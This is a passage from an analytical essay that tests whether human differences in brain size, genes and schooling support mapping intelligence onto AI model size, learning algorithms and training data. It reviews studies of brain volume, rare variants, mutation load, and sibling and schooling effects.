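| Cox's team, 2019 | 18,426 | 0.276 | g estimated from four tests |

The correction in the table adjusts for samples, such as university students, whose scores cover a narrower range than the population's. A narrower range lowers a correlation even when the underlying relation is the same.

Pietschnig, Gerdesmann and colleagues (2022), in *Of differing methods, disputed estimates and discordant interpretations*, tested how much such choices matter by analyzing 454 results from 86 studies, with more than 26,000 people, under many combinations of reasonable choices. The resulting correlations ranged from 0.10 to 0.37, but most were in the mid-0.20s, and three-quarters were no higher than 0.26. The correlation held for both sexes and for children as well as adults. It was higher in healthy people and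 with tests that measure g well. The team also found signs that researchers had published strong results more readily than weak ones, and that the reported correlations had shrunk over the years.

A correlation of 0.24 is therefore a good estimate for an ordinary study with an ordinary test. People whose brains are one SD larger than average would then score about 3.6 IQ points higher on average. A somewhat higher figure is fairer for the link between brain size and ability itself, because measurement error in the tests lowers the observed correlation. About 0.3 seems reasonable, and 0.4 is possible but depends on a small set of older studies.

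### Brothers and sisters

The correlation could arise even if larger brains don't make people cleverer. Children in richer families may get better food, which helps their brains grow, and better schooling. The correlation could also arise genetically if intelligent people tend to marry people with large heads. Their children would inherit genes for both traits, and after some generations the two traits would go together in the population even if neither affected the other.

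Comparing siblings removes both explanations. Siblings grow up in the same household, and each gets a random half of each parent's genes, so a child who inherits a gene for a large head is no more likely than a brother or sister to inherit an unrelated gene for intelligence. Early sibling comparisons had fewer than 100 participants and found no link. *The Causal Influence of Brain Size on Human Intelligence* (2019), by James Lee and his colleagues, used 1,022 people from the Human Connectome Project, an American brain-scanning study that includes many twins and siblings. Within families, the correlation between brain volume and intelligence was 0.18 after correction for measurement error. In a second sample of 2,698 people from Minnesota, with head circumference instead of scans, it was 0.19.

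The sibling with the larger brain tends to score higher. The correlation between siblings is lower than the roughly 0.3 found among unrelated people after a similar correction, which suggests that family background or the choice of partners produces part of the correlation among unrelated people. But even in a shared home, one sibling may have had a difficult birth, a serious infection or a harmful mutation, any of which can reduce both brain size and ability.

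### Genetic variants as natural experiments

A parent who carries two versions of a gene passes one to each child at random. Lee and Morris (2025), in *Three Promising Directions in the Study of Intelligence With Genetic Methods*, compare this to assigning patients to a treatment by coin toss. If one version makes the brain slightly larger, the children who inherit it are like the treated group, and researchers can check whether they also score higher on tests.

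The first step is to find such genes with a genome-wide association study (GWAS), which tests millions of places in the genome for a statistical link with a trait. Jansen, Nagel and colleagues (2020), in *Genome-wide meta-analysis of brain volume*, combined data from three groups totaling 47,316 people: brain volume for 17,062, the volume inside the skull for 11,373 and head circumference for 18,881. They compared the results with an existing GWAS of intelligence in 269,867 people.

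The usual method for turning such results into an estimate of cause and effect is Mendelian randomization. For a single variant, the calculation is a division:

effect of brain volume on ability = variant's effect on ability ÷ variant's effect on brain volume

If a variant adds 0.05 SD to brain volume and 0.0077 SD to ability, dividing the second effect by the first suggests that an extra SD of brain volume would add 0.154 SD of ability, or about 2.3 IQ points. Jansen and colleagues obtained this figure from their brain-volume variants taken together. When they started from variants linked to intelligence instead, an extra SD of intelligence appeared to add 0.139 SD of brain volume.

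Mendelian randomization gives a wrong estimate when a gene affects both traits by separate routes, because the division treats the gene's whole effect on ability as an effect of brain volume. Suppose the true effect of brain volume is only 0.10. The variant in the example then adds 0.005 SD of ability by enlarging the brain. If it adds another 0.0027 SD by making synapses work better, its total effect is again 0.0077 and the calculation still gives 0.154. With many variants, such errors cancel out if the side effects are harmful as often as they are helpful, but not if genes that promote growth usually help neurons in other ways too.

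A genetic variant could make a child healthier in general, and the healthier child might have both a larger brain and a better test score. This is plausible because most of the 92 genes that Jansen and colleagues linked to both brain volume and test scores regulate cell growth, and such genes are active all over the body. The genetic influences on brain volume also overlap with those on birth weight (a genetic correlation of 0.26) and body mass index (0.17).

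The apparent effect of intelligence on brain volume is also odd, because nearly two-thirds of the people in the brain-volume GWAS had measurements of the skull or head, and an adult's skull doesn't grow through thinking. One possible explanation is that parents who carry genes for higher ability may also feed and look after their children better. Another is that the method can produce a false result. If larger brains raise ability, some of the variants linked to ability will be ones that enlarge the brain, and these can make ability appear to affect brain size when it doesn't.

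Lee and Morris prefer a simpler test. If brain size affects ability, every variant that enlarges the brain should also raise ability, unless it does some offsetting harm. But a variant can raise ability without changing brain size. In the data of Jansen and colleagues, all 24 of the leading brain-volume variants affected brain volume and intelligence in the same direction, while only 151 of the 243 leading intelligence variants (62%) did. About half would do so by chance.

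Lee and Morris conclude that the link between brain volume and intelligence is "probably causal", but they note that the perfect agreement weakens when researchers include the additional variants affecting brain size that larger studies have since found. They suspect that total volume is a good proxy for something else, perhaps the number of neurons in certain important regions. If they are right, the cause would still be a kind of size, and closer to a parameter count than volume is. However, generally healthy development would also produce agreement that is strong but imperfect, and it has no counterpart among Shulman's three inputs.

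Chou, Fiecas and colleagues (2025), in *Cerebral cortical structures linked to intelligence*, looked for the part of the brain most closely linked to test scores. They used brain scans and scores from 11,289 UK Biobank volunteers and divided the cortex into regions, grouping areas whose growth depends on the same genes. The total surface area of the cortex predicted 2.7% of the variation in scores, which corresponds to a correlation of about 0.16. The best single region, on the upper side of the frontal lobe, predicted 2.8%. When they adjusted for total area, the association between that region and scores fell by four-fifths, so a large frontal region goes with higher scores mainly because people who have one tend to have a large cortex overall.

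Using Mendelian randomization, Chou and colleagues estimated that total surface area has an effect of 0.13 on intelligence and that intelligence has an effect of 0.31 on total surface area, although the second estimate is imprecise (anywhere from 0.12 to 0.49). The thickness of the cortex had no detectable effect on intelligence. They also report that three frontal and temporal regions influence intelligence, but unlike the result for total area, none of these results passes the strict threshold they set to account for testing so many regions. For now, the evidence for an effect on intelligence is stronger for the overall size of the cortex than for any particular part of it.

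### A small share of the differences

The genetic correlation of 0.24 that Shulman cited in 2021 comes from Jansen and colleagues. Its square is the share of genetic variation that brain volume and intelligence have in common:

0.24² ≈ 0.058

About 6% of the genetic variation in intelligence is associated with genetic variation in brain volume, so the other 94% must have other causes. Random error in the tests doesn't explain why the 6% figure is so low, because it doesn't reduce a genetic correlation as it does an ordinary one. However, head circumference is an imperfect substitute for brain volume, and the 6% figure covers only the fairly common genetic variants that a GWAS can detect. If some genes affect both traits separately, brain size itself explains less than 6%.

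Brain size is thus a real but minor reason why some people are more able than others. This doesn't count much against the mapping, because the standard deviation of people's brain size is only about 10% of the average. Among a hundred language models with between 90 and 110 billion parameters, trained on data of very uneven quality, size would explain little of the difference in ability, but a model a third as large could still be clearly worse than all of them.

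The positive effect also doesn't favor the mapping over the algorithms view. On Yudkowsky's account too, people with larger brains should do slightly better on tests, because human algorithms make good use of extra tissue. The two views could differ on whether the effect, when extended to the size of a chimpanzee's brain, is large enough to account for the difference between chimpanzees and people.

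### From people to chimpanzees

Shulman and Christiano have both extrapolated the human figures far beyond the human range. On the Dwarkesh Podcast, Shulman took the SD of brain size to be about 10% and its correlation with ability to be 0.25. He counted a doubling of brain size as about eight SDs, which gives a gain in ability of 8 × 0.25 = 2 SDs, or 30 IQ points. He weighed this modest gain against the extra energy a larger brain needs.

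By contrast, Christiano said in the conversation with Yudkowsky that extrapolating the human trend gives a difference of about four standard deviations between a human and a chimpanzee, which would put the chimpanzee at the level of a person with an IQ of 40. He had expected chimpanzees to be far less intelligent than that. After allowing for some human adaptations to culture, they seemed to him to be roughly where the trend would put them, so he took more seriously the idea that humans differ mostly in "hardware".

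The calculation works best on a logarithmic scale, which treats every doubling as the same step. On an ordinary scale, going from human to chimpanzee size is a loss of 67%, while the same step in the other direction is a gain of 200%. If r is the correlation and s is the SD of brain size as a fraction of the average, then

difference in ability (in SDs) = r × ln(ratio of brain sizes) ÷ s

The natural log of a threefold ratio is about 1.10. With r = 0.3 and s = 0.12, the brains differ by 9.2 SDs in size and about 2.7 SDs in ability. With r = 0.4 and s = 0.10, they differ by 11 SDs in size and about 4.4 SDs in ability. Christiano's figure of four SDs is near the top of this range.

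| Value of r | Where it comes from | Difference if s = 12% | Difference if s = 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.154 | Genetic variants (Jansen and colleagues) | 1.4 SD | 1.7 SD |
| 0.18 | Siblings (Lee's team, 2019) | 1.6 SD | 2.0 SD |
| 0.24 | Typical scan study | 2.2 SD | 2.6 SD |
| 0.30 | Scan studies, allowing for test error | 2.7 SD | 3.3 SD |
| 0.40 | Highest estimate with the best tests | 3.7 SD | 4.4 SD |

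The first two rows are important because the extrapolation assumes that brain size causes the whole difference in ability. Estimates from attempts to isolate the causal effect of brain size are 1.4 to 2.0 SDs, half of Christiano's figure or less.

The SD of brain size is also uncertain. *The evolution of human intelligence* (2006) combines 19 MRI studies and estimates that genetic differences alone give human brain size an SD of about 7.8% of the average. In Chou and colleagues' sample, the cortex's surface area has an SD of about 8% within each sex. If 8% is also right for brain volume, every figure in the last column rises by a quarter, and the highest becomes 5.5 SDs.

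### Outside the range of the data

Almost everyone's brain is within three standard deviations of the average human size, but a chimpanzee's is nine to eleven below it. A relation that looks straight over a short range can curve over a longer one, and the scans are no evidence of how brain size relates to test scores that far from the average.

The slope might also be steeper across species than among people. When a person's brain is unusually large or small, the rest of the design is still suited to a brain of ordinary human size. When a whole species evolves a larger brain, selection has time to adjust the wiring and the timing of growth to match. If the slope is steeper across species, Christiano's calculation gives too low a figure. But an advocate of the mapping who relies on this argument has to accept that part of the benefit comes from changes in design.

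Lee and Morris suspect that the neurons in a few regions matter most. If so, volume measures those neurons only roughly, and the correlation with volume also understates their effect. But humans have only about 2.5 times as many cortical neurons as chimpanzees, and using 2.5 instead of 3 lowers the range from 2.7 to 4.4 SDs to about 2.3 to 3.7.

Yudkowsky thought the comparison with a person of IQ 40 was unfair. In the transcript of his discussion with Christiano and Cotra, he replied that such people "may be mostly sufficiently-damaged humans, not scaled-down humans". Enough damage can leave a person in a coma, less capable than any healthy ape, but this doesn't show what a small, healthy brain of human design could do. Christiano answered that a coma is much more than four standard deviations below average. He accepted the general point, and guessed that he had more respect for chimpanzees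 than Yudkowsky did.

Genetic evidence supports Yudkowsky's point about damage. Of the 343 genes that Jansen and colleagues linked to brain volume, 89 can cause a disorder when a single severe mutation disrupts them, more than expected by chance. Many of these disorders involve abnormal brain development, and some make the brain unusually large or small. People with very small brains therefore usually have something else wrong with them, so they can't show the effect of size alone. The nearest thing to a healthy scaled-down human may be the extinct *Homo floresiensis*, which had a brain the size of an ape's and apparently made sophisticated stone tools.

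The slope comes mostly from healthy people, so his objection doesn't invalidate it, but it does remove the only available check on the answer. To say that brain size accounts for the whole difference between chimpanzees and humans, we would have to know how large that difference is, and no IQ test puts the two species on one scale. If chimpanzees are four SDs below the human average, brain size explains all of the difference with the highest slope in the table and less than half with the lowest. If ten is a fairer figure, brain size explains less than half with any of those slopes. Christiano's impression that chimpanzees fall about where the trend predicts therefore rests on his own estimate of how clever they are. Yudkowsky, who told Christiano that what humans do "is not just scaled-up chimpstuff", puts them much lower.

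### Men's and women's brains

Comparing men and women provides a check within the human range, since men have larger brains on average. Among the volunteers studied by Chou and colleagues, men's cortical surface area was 11% greater, a difference of 1.27 SDs. On the short reasoning test, men scored only 0.12 SD higher on average, or about two IQ points. Given the difference in area, the expected gap would be 0.38 SD with a slope of 0.3, or 0.51 SD with a slope of 0.4.

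Defenders of the larger slopes can reply that men have bigger bodies and that part of the additional brain serves the body. However, Nave's team found that brain size and ability are still correlated after adjusting for height. Women's brains may also make up for their smaller size in some other way, such as a different arrangement of neurons. If so, differences in organization among healthy people can offset a size difference of more than one SD, as proponents of the algorithms view would say.

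The sex difference is less of a problem for the smaller slopes. The slope of 0.13 that Chou and colleagues estimated from genetic variants predicts a gap of 0.17 SD, close to the 0.12 SD they observed. The match may be partly luck, because UK Biobank volunteers are not a representative sample and one two-minute test is a poor basis for comparing the sexes. Even so, the comparison fits the upper rows of the extrapolation table better than the rows Christiano needs. In those upper rows, a threefold difference in brain size corresponds to less than two SDs of ability.

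## The genetic differences in ability that brain size does not explain

Brain volume is associated with only about 6% of the genetic variation in intelligence, so most of that variation must affect intelligence in other ways. Shulman suggested four possibilities in his 2021 message.

| Candidate | How it could affect ability | Place in the mapping |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful mutations | Fewer neurons, faulty synapses, poor wiring or poor general health | Size if neurons are missing; otherwise architecture, learning algorithm or no place |
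| Allocation of attention | More thought about abstractions, less about immediate sights and sounds | Reward as the cause, experience as the result |
| Length of the learning period | A longer childhood, or synapses that stay changeable for longer | Experience, and partly the learning algorithm |
| Motivation for sustained thought | Readiness to follow a long chain of reasoning | Reward, and more computation on each problem |

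The last three fit the mapping fairly well, although reward and experience are as hard to separate among people as among species. The length of childhood differs much more between species than between people, so a human gene variant is more likely to prolong learning by keeping synapses changeable, as *SRGAP2C* does in mice, than by lengthening childhood. Harmful mutations, which geneticists have studied most directly, fit the mapping worst.

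### Why selection leaves harmful mutations in place

New mutations appear in every generation. Selection removes the harmful ones slowly, because most of them only slightly reduce the number of children a carrier has. The number of harmful variants stabilizes when mutation adds them as fast as selection removes them, which biologists call mutation-selection balance.

Suppose that mutation damages one in 100,000 copies of a gene per generation (u), and that each damaged copy reduces its carrier's number of children by a fraction s. If damaged copies make up a share q of all copies, selection removes about s × q of them per generation. The balance is then

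u = s × q, so q = u ÷ s

If carriers have 1% fewer children, damaged copies settle at 1 in 1,000, but if they have only 0.1% fewer, the figure is 1 in 100. With 1,000 such genes and two copies of each, the average person carries two damaged copies under the stronger selection and 20 under the weaker. If each damaged copy lowers ability by 0.05 SD, the average loss is 0.1 SD in the first case and 1 SD in the second. People also differ by chance in how many they carry, which produces about 0.5% of the variation in ability in the first case and 5% in the second.

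Shulman's example was schizophrenia. Selection acts against the variants that raise the risk, but mutations in a great many genes can raise it, and new ones keep appearing. He added that where intelligence benefits an animal less, selection should remove fewer of the mutations that lower it, leaving "more standing junk". This would be another reason for an elephant to be less clever than its brain size suggests, but only if the mutations do little other harm.

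### Rare variants that damage proteins

In *The impact of rare protein coding genetic variation on adult cognitive function*, Chen, Tian and colleagues (2023) searched the sequenced protein-coding genes of about 455,000 UK Biobank volunteers for variants present in fewer than one in 100,000 gene copies. People with more protein-damaging variants had less education, slower reactions and lower reasoning scores. The link was strongest for genes that seldom have broken copies in the population, which suggests that selection removes those copies.

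Eight genes were individually associated with cognitive ability. The 79 people with a broken *KDM5B* who had taken the reasoning test scored 0.55 SD lower on average than non-carriers, or about eight IQ points. For *RC3H2* the difference was 1.13 SD, but that estimate comes from only 16 carriers. Such variants have large effects on the people who carry them, but they are too rare to explain much of the variation in the population.

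*Imputation of fluid intelligence scores reduces ascertainment bias and increases power* (van den Berg, Malawsky and colleagues, October 2026) extended the list to 26 genes. Many volunteers had never taken the reasoning test, so the team predicted their scores from 82 other measurements. This enlarged the sample, but the predicted scores probably reflect social background to some extent. Rare variants in all 26 genes were associated with lower scores, typically by 0.25 to 1 SD. Fourteen of the genes were already known to cause developmental disorders, but the results hardly changed when the team excluded people with a recorded diagnosis. The team tested only variants likely to damage a protein, so it is unsurprising that all the associations were with lower scores.

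*Analysis of rare coding variants in schizophrenia-associated genes and generalised cognition* (Fenner, Holmans and colleagues, 2026) tested Shulman's example more directly. Among 76,783 people without schizophrenia, those with damaging variants tended to have lower general ability, and the link was stronger for variants in genes tied to the illness. These mutations apparently impair thinking even in people who never develop schizophrenia.

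The evidence supports his suggestion about animals less well. Chen and colleagues found that damage to six of their eight genes was also associated with differences outside cognition. For *KDM5B* these included weaker grip, lower bone density and bipolar disorder. An elephant with weak muscles and bones would have fewer calves even if it had little need for intelligence, so selection should remove many of the same mutations in elephants too.

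### How much rare variants explain

Protein-damaging variants are only part of the mutation load, since most DNA lies outside the protein-coding genes. In *Genomic analysis of family data reveals additional genetic effects on intelligence* (2018), Hill, Arslan and colleagues tried to estimate the rest from about 20,000 people in Scotland, most of whom had relatives in the sample. Close relatives share long stretches of DNA, including rare variants that a standard genetic test misses. Common variants accounted for 23% of the differences in general ability, and the additional genetic similarity among relatives accounted for another 31%.

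Relatives also share surroundings. The team adjusted for those shared by couples, siblings and households, but not for others, such as a school that cousins both attended. *The missing heritability question is now (mostly) answered* warns that estimates based on kinship contain an "unbounded amount of environmental confounding". To address this problem, Hill and colleagues repeated the analysis with 7,019 unrelated people and inferred which rarer variants they carried. Variants with a frequency of 0.1 to 1% accounted for 23% of the differences in ability, though the margin of error runs from about 4 to 41%. Neither analysis could show whether the rare variants mostly lowered ability, as the mutation-load explanation requires.

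*Estimation and mapping of the missing heritability of human phenotypes* (Wainschtein, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a much larger study, measured the variants directly in the whole genomes of 347,630 UK Biobank volunteers. Sequenced variants accounted for 33% of the variation in reasoning scores, compared with 41% in an estimate from relatives. The reasoning test is short, and van den Berg and colleagues found that scores from repeated attempts correlate at about 0.6. Dividing 33% by 0.6 to correct for this measurement error gives 55%, close to the total in the Scottish study.

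Rare variants accounted for less of that total than the Scottish figures suggest, at least for the average trait. Across 34 traits, Wainschtein and colleagues attribute about 22% of the heritability found by sequencing to variants with a frequency below 1%. The share was highest for education, at about 43%. Their estimates for reasoning and education were too high until they corrected for people's birthplaces. Rare variants are often concentrated in particular places, so local differences in schooling may also have inflated the Scottish estimate.

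*Common and rare genetic variant associations with cognitive performance across development* (Malawsky, Koko and colleagues, 2026) gives much smaller figures for protein-damaging variants alone: 1.4% of the variation in IQ at age four and, from an estimate it cites, about 1% in adults. In the whole-genome study, protein-coding variants accounted for 21% of rare-variant heritability on average. If that share holds for intelligence, and coding variants explain 1% of the variation, then all rare variants together explain roughly 5%.

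| Estimate | Variants counted | Share of differences in ability |
|---|---|---|
| Hill and colleagues, relatives | Those missed by standard tests | 31% |
| Hill and colleagues, unrelated people | Frequency of 0.1–1% | 23% (about 4–41%) |
| Calculated from protein-coding variants | All rare variants | About 5% |

Rare variants could therefore account for anything from a tenth to nearly half of the heritable differences in ability. *Is missing heritability actually missing?* gives a reason to favor the lower end. In its calculations, rare variants explain much of the heritable variation only when selection coefficients are above about 0.001, far higher than the typical estimate for brain-related traits. At a coefficient of 0.00001, they explain only about 1% of it.

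That argument does not rule out a large mutation load. When selection is very weak, the simple formula q = u ÷ s no longer holds, and a slightly harmful variant can become common by chance. The mutations Shulman had in mind could therefore be among the common variants, where they are harder to recognize.

### Common variants and the pathways they implicate

The largest GWAS of intelligence so far, by van den Berg and colleagues, combined data from 490,700 people and found 620 separate signals, each with a tiny effect. According to *The distance between genotype and human intelligence is long*, a typical variant explains 0.01 to 0.02% of the variation in intelligence. If half of all copies of the gene carry the variant, 0.02% corresponds to about 0.02 SD, or 0.3 IQ points, per copy.

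Geneticists check whether the genes near these signals share a function more often than chance would predict. Genome-wide studies of intelligence point to genes that help form neurons, regulate synapses and produce myelin, the fatty coating that speeds signals along nerve fibers. A gene for neuron formation might change how many neurons a child has, which corresponds to model size, or where they settle and what they connect to, which corresponds to architecture. A synapse gene might change the number of synapses, the rule by which they learn, or how reliably they transmit. Myelin has no obvious counterpart among Shulman's three inputs, because speeding up nerve signals is like using a faster chip.

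The lists also don't show the direction of the effect or the stage of life at which it matters. In their 2021 review, Deary and colleagues concluded that "mechanistic accounts are lacking". In *Those Evenings of the Brain*, Deary, Harris and colleagues (2026) still described themselves as working "toward" a molecular biology of intelligence. The mapping view and the algorithms view both predict that genes for building brains will affect how well brains work, so the pathways give very little reason to favor one over the other.

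Changes with age are more suggestive. Malawsky and colleagues followed IQ from age 4 to 16 in 6,495 British children. As the children grew, common variants linked to education and ability predicted IQ better, while rare damaging variants predicted it less well. If common variants affect curiosity or the speed of learning, their influence would grow in this way because small differences would accumulate. The effect of rare variants looks more like early damage that children partly overcome, and the team suggests recovery from childhood illness as one cause. But the influence of common variants would also grow if some of the genes involved became active later, and the team warns against comparing the two genetic scores too closely.

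### Smaller effects within families

A GWAS of unrelated people can overstate what a variant does to the person who carries it. A variant that happens to be more common in a region with good schools will be associated with higher scores even if it has no effect on the brain. When people with high ability tend to have children together, variants that raise ability end up in the same children, so the estimated effect of each variant includes part of the effect of the others. Parents also carry the variants they pass on, which may have influenced their income, their patience or the number of books in the house, and these may affect the child's scores.

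Comparing siblings removes most of this, as it did for brain size. *Within-sibship genome-wide association analyses decrease bias in estimates of direct genetic effects* (Howe, Nivard and colleagues, 2022) used data on about 178,000 siblings from 19 studies. Within families, the estimated effects of genetic variants shrank by 22% for cognitive ability and 47% for education. Heritability depends on the square of the effects, so it shrinks more. The estimate for cognitive ability fell from 0.24 to 0.14, close to the value of about 0.15 expected from a 22% reduction in effects (0.78² × 0.24).

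The true shrinkage for ability may be smaller. Van den Berg and colleagues cite a later within-family estimate of 0.19, the same as the figure from the largest earlier GWAS of unrelated people. Malawsky and colleagues found no clear shrinkage for rare damaging variants, though they could check this in only 958 families.

Where the shrinkage comes from parents' influence on the home, part of the apparent genetic effect belongs under experience in Shulman's mapping. The effect that remains within families also depends on more than how the brain is built. If one sister inherits a greater liking for puzzles and practices them for years, her higher score counts as a direct genetic effect in a sibling study, even though it arose through reward and experience.

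### Millidge's puzzle

Beren Millidge, a researcher in neuroscience and machine learning, points out an apparent conflict between human differences and AI scaling laws. In AI, error falls slowly as models grow. With an illustrative exponent of 0.1, a model with 30% more parameters has only about 2.6% less reducible error (1.3^−0.1 ≈ 0.974). Human brain size varies by about 30% in either direction, so it should make little difference to ability. Yet someone three standard deviations above the average IQ may make discoveries in mathematics, while someone three below struggles with simple intellectual tasks.

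Millidge offers four explanations. One is that a tiny reduction in error near the human level may make many more tasks solvable, so that small differences in error look enormous in practice. Another is that human differences may be small, and seem large because testers choose problems that only some people can solve. They leave out the vast number that nearly everyone finds easy, such as recognizing a chair, and those that nobody can solve.

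His third explanation is mutation load. He guesses that harmful mutations add noise to the brain's signals, which would do the most damage to long chains of reasoning. A chain of 50 steps succeeds 61% of the time if each step succeeds 99% of the time, but 36% of the time if each step succeeds 98% of the time. Noise could also explain why people with higher IQs react faster, since someone with noisier brain signals needs longer to be sure of what they have seen. The slower reactions that Chen and colleagues found in carriers of damaging variants fit this idea, but slow nerve fibers or poor health would also explain them.

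On this account, a person with no harmful mutations would be cleverer than anyone alive. Millidge points out that forecasts based on the computation needed to match a human brain might therefore put human-level AI too late, because a system with that much computation might be well above the actual human level.

His last explanation was that people differ in brain architecture, so that some brains get more from the same number of neurons. He thought this unlikely because large differences in design should be visible in brain scans and would probably divide people into distinct types, whereas IQ varies smoothly. He favored a combination of the first and third explanations, with a little of the second.

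One reader of Millidge's post objected that he was wrong to say that genes hardly affect a person's training data, because a child who loves company will learn mostly about people, and one who rotates shapes in their head in every spare moment will become very good at it. Millidge replied that general aptitude can be separated from interest in particular subjects. Genetic evidence partly supports him. Deary and colleagues report that a general genetic factor accounts for about 58% of the genetic variation across seven cognitive tests, which a taste for one subject, such as geometry, would not produce. The support is only partial because a general readiness to concentrate might also produce such a factor.

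The same reader suggested that people differ in the brain's equivalent of hyperparameters, the settings that developers choose before training, such as the learning-rate schedule. The strength of a synapse depends on the timing of signals, and many small genetic differences could slightly alter how it does. Millidge accepted that this explains a smooth range of ability better than differences in architecture do. Another reader, a geneticist and neuroscientist, proposed that if synapses recovered 10% faster after each signal, the effect might resemble having 10% more neurons. In Shulman's terms, the first suggestion concerns the learning algorithm, and the second is closer to hardware speed than to size.

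### Faults and progress

A third reader compared people to models trained with slightly different settings on defective chips, some of which multiply numbers wrongly. Such defects would hide much of the effect of size among individuals but average out in comparisons between species. If the analogy is right, it is a second reason, besides the narrow range of human brain sizes, not to judge the benefit of larger models by the weak link between brain size and ability among people.

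It would also limit the support that human genetics can give the mapping. Two laptops of the same model may differ because one has a faulty memory chip, but repairing the chip doesn't show how the manufacturer will make next year's laptop faster. AI developers can copy a trained model exactly, so the copies don't accumulate mutations as a population of animals does. The ability that people lose to mutations therefore has no counterpart in the progress from one AI model to the next, whatever drives that progress.

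The comparison with faults suits rare protein-damaging variants well, but these explain only about 1% of the differences in ability among adults. It is unclear whether the comparison suits common variants, because a GWAS shows which version of a variant goes with higher scores, but not whether the lower-scoring version is a fault or the higher-scoring one an improvement. If many of these common variants adjust how synapses learn, they have a counterpart in AI, because developers also improve models by tuning the learning algorithm. That would support the algorithms view only slightly, since Yudkowsky has in mind much larger improvements than better settings.

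Geneticists could use the genomes of other apes to work out which version of each common variant is older. If the newer version usually lowers ability, slightly harmful mutations probably explain much of the variation. If it raises ability about as often as it lowers it, tradeoffs or recent improvements become more likely, and geneticists could then test whether those variants change learning, motivation or the number of neurons.

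## Childhood, schooling and culture as sources of experience

Experience is the easiest of the three inputs in Shulman's mapping to change on purpose. Governments change it by making children stay in school longer, and psychologists have changed it by raising apes like human children. Comparisons between species are less useful here, because species that learn for longer also differ in many other ways.

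### Long childhoods and large brains

Young chimpanzees usually nurse until they are about five. Children in foraging societies stop at two or three, but most of them can't collect as much food as they eat until their late teens. Hawkes (2023) notes in *Life history impacts on infancy and the evolution of human social cognition* that great apes feed themselves after weaning, and that people mature more slowly and live longer than apes but have shorter gaps between births. A human mother can therefore have several children who all still depend on others for food. According to *The human life history is adapted to exploit the adaptive advantages*, skilled foraging and cooperation support both the slow childhood and the large brain, and people learn the necessary skills and social rules from one another.

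Street, Navarrete and colleagues (2017), in *Coevolution of cultural intelligence, extended life history, sociality, and brain size*, looked for the same combination in other primates. Their databases covered 184 species, according to *The reach of gene–culture coevolution in animals*, and they adjusted for how much scientists had studied each one. Species with more records of social learning had larger brains, lived in larger groups and had longer reproductive lives. Species with larger brains also had longer juvenile periods. But social learning was linked to the length of adult life rather than of childhood, which counts slightly against the view that childhood is the training period. Adults may keep learning, and those that live longer can also give the young more time to learn from them.

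These traits probably evolved together because each makes the others more useful. A bigger brain learns more each year, and a longer life leaves more time to use what was learned. *The Cultural Brain Hypothesis* (Muthukrishna, Doebeli and colleagues, 2018) presents a mathematical model in which brain size, group size, childhood and social learning all promote one another. Hawkes proposes that slower growth came first. Barbara Finlay and her colleagues found that the length of development determines brain size in mammals, so slower growth could have given our ancestors larger brains. Better learning would then be a consequence of larger brains rather than the reason they evolved.

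Researchers can't easily determine the order of the causes from statistics. Shultz and Dunbar (2022), in *Socioecological complexity in primate groups and its cognitive correlates*, used path analysis, which compares the correlations that different chains of causes would produce. The method can reject some chains, but it can't distinguish a chain that runs from childhood through brain size to social learning from one that runs the opposite way, because both predict the same correlations. The strongest correlation doesn't reveal the main cause either. Street and colleagues found that lifespan generally predicted brain size better than group size did, but when two causes rise together, the one that biologists measure more accurately tends to look like the better predictor.

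It is also uncertain how much other primates gain from learning from one another. *Why are there so many explanations for primate brain evolution?* cites a study of female baboons in which foraging skill at weaning, at about one year old, predicted lifetime reproductive success. If the important skills are in place by then, what a baboon later learns from its group can't matter very much.

### What a year of school adds

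People with more schooling score higher on intelligence tests, but abler children also tend to stay in school longer. Ritchie and Tucker-Drob (2018), in *How much does education improve intelligence?*, combined 142 estimates from studies that tried to separate the effect of schooling from this tendency. The studies covered 615,812 people and used three designs.

| Design | Average age when tested | IQ points per year of school | After correction for publication bias |
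|---|---|---|---|
| Adjust for a test taken before schooling differed | 63 | 1.2 | 1.1 |
| Compare people before and after a law lengthened schooling | 48 | 2.1 | 1.4 |
| Compare children on either side of the birthday cutoff for starting school | 10 | 5.2 | 4.2 |

The correction adjusts for journals being more likely to publish striking results. The highest figure comes from children who were still at school, and Ritchie and Tucker-Drob found no study of whether their gains lasted into adulthood. Children gained 6.2 points on tests of material that schools teach directly, compared with 3.8 on the other tests.

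The lowest figure has a different problem, which comes from errors in the early test scores. Suppose that two children both score 100 at age 11 and only one goes on to university. That child is more likely to have had a bad day at 11 and scored below their ability, so part of the later difference between the two already existed. *A formal model accounting for measurement reliability shows attenuated effect* allows for such errors and finds a weaker effect of higher education.

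Changes in the law give the most trustworthy estimate of schooling's effect on IQ, because pupils don't choose when they are born or when a reform reaches their district. In the 1950s and 1960s, Norway added two years of compulsory schooling in some districts before others, and an analysis of military tests estimated that each extra year raised IQ by 3.7 points. Studies of this kind are imprecise, and they measure the effect only on pupils who would otherwise have left school earlier.

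A year of school adds about two IQ points, roughly as much as an extra standard deviation of brain volume, whose effect is estimated from genetic variants at 2.3 points. Experience could therefore explain large differences between people, since some have ten more years of schooling than others and hardly anyone has a brain twice the average size. But ten years may not add ten times as much as one, and Ritchie and Tucker-Drob knew of no rigorous study that had tested this.

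They also couldn't determine whether schooling raises general ability or only particular skills. Ritchie, Bates and Deary (2015), in *Is Education Associated With Improvements in General Cognitive Ability*, examined this in 1,091 Scots who took an intelligence test at 11 and ten tests at about 70. If schooling raised g, the general factor, it should have raised every score in proportion to how strongly that score depends on g. In the best-fitting model, schooling instead raised seven of the ten scores directly and had no effect on g. Memory for a story rose most. This is moderate evidence, because a model in which schooling worked only through g also fitted well, and the participants' years of schooling partly reflected their own choices.

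If the best-fitting model is right, experience gives people more skills without making them much better at acquiring new ones. That is compatible with the mapping, since a language model also learns its abilities from data. But something else, such as brain size or the learning algorithm, would have to explain the speed of learning.

More schooling doesn't seem to enlarge the brain. Britain raised the school-leaving age from 15 to 16 in 1972. *No effect of additional education on long-term brain structure* (Judd and Kievit, 2025) compared brain scans, taken decades later, of UK Biobank volunteers born shortly before and after the cutoff date. It found no effect on brain volume, cortical area or thickness, or any of the smaller regions it examined. Only about 10% of the volunteers would have left school earlier without the law, so the study could have missed a small effect. Scans also can't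 show the strength of individual synapses, where much of what a pupil learns is presumably stored. Similarly, training an AI model changes the values of its parameters but not their number.

### Apes with a human upbringing

In the early twentieth century, psychologists began to raise chimpanzees in human homes. None of them learned to speak, which *A Longitudinal Assessment of Vocabulary Retention in Symbol-Competent Chimpanzees (Pan troglodytes)* attributes partly to the animals' anatomy. Later researchers therefore taught apes sign language or symbols. From the age of three days, a chimpanzee called Tatu followed the daily routine of a human child, and her caregivers used only American Sign Language around her. *Sign Language Studies with Chimpanzees in Sanctuary* reports that Tatu used about 135 signs at age five and 215 at 43.

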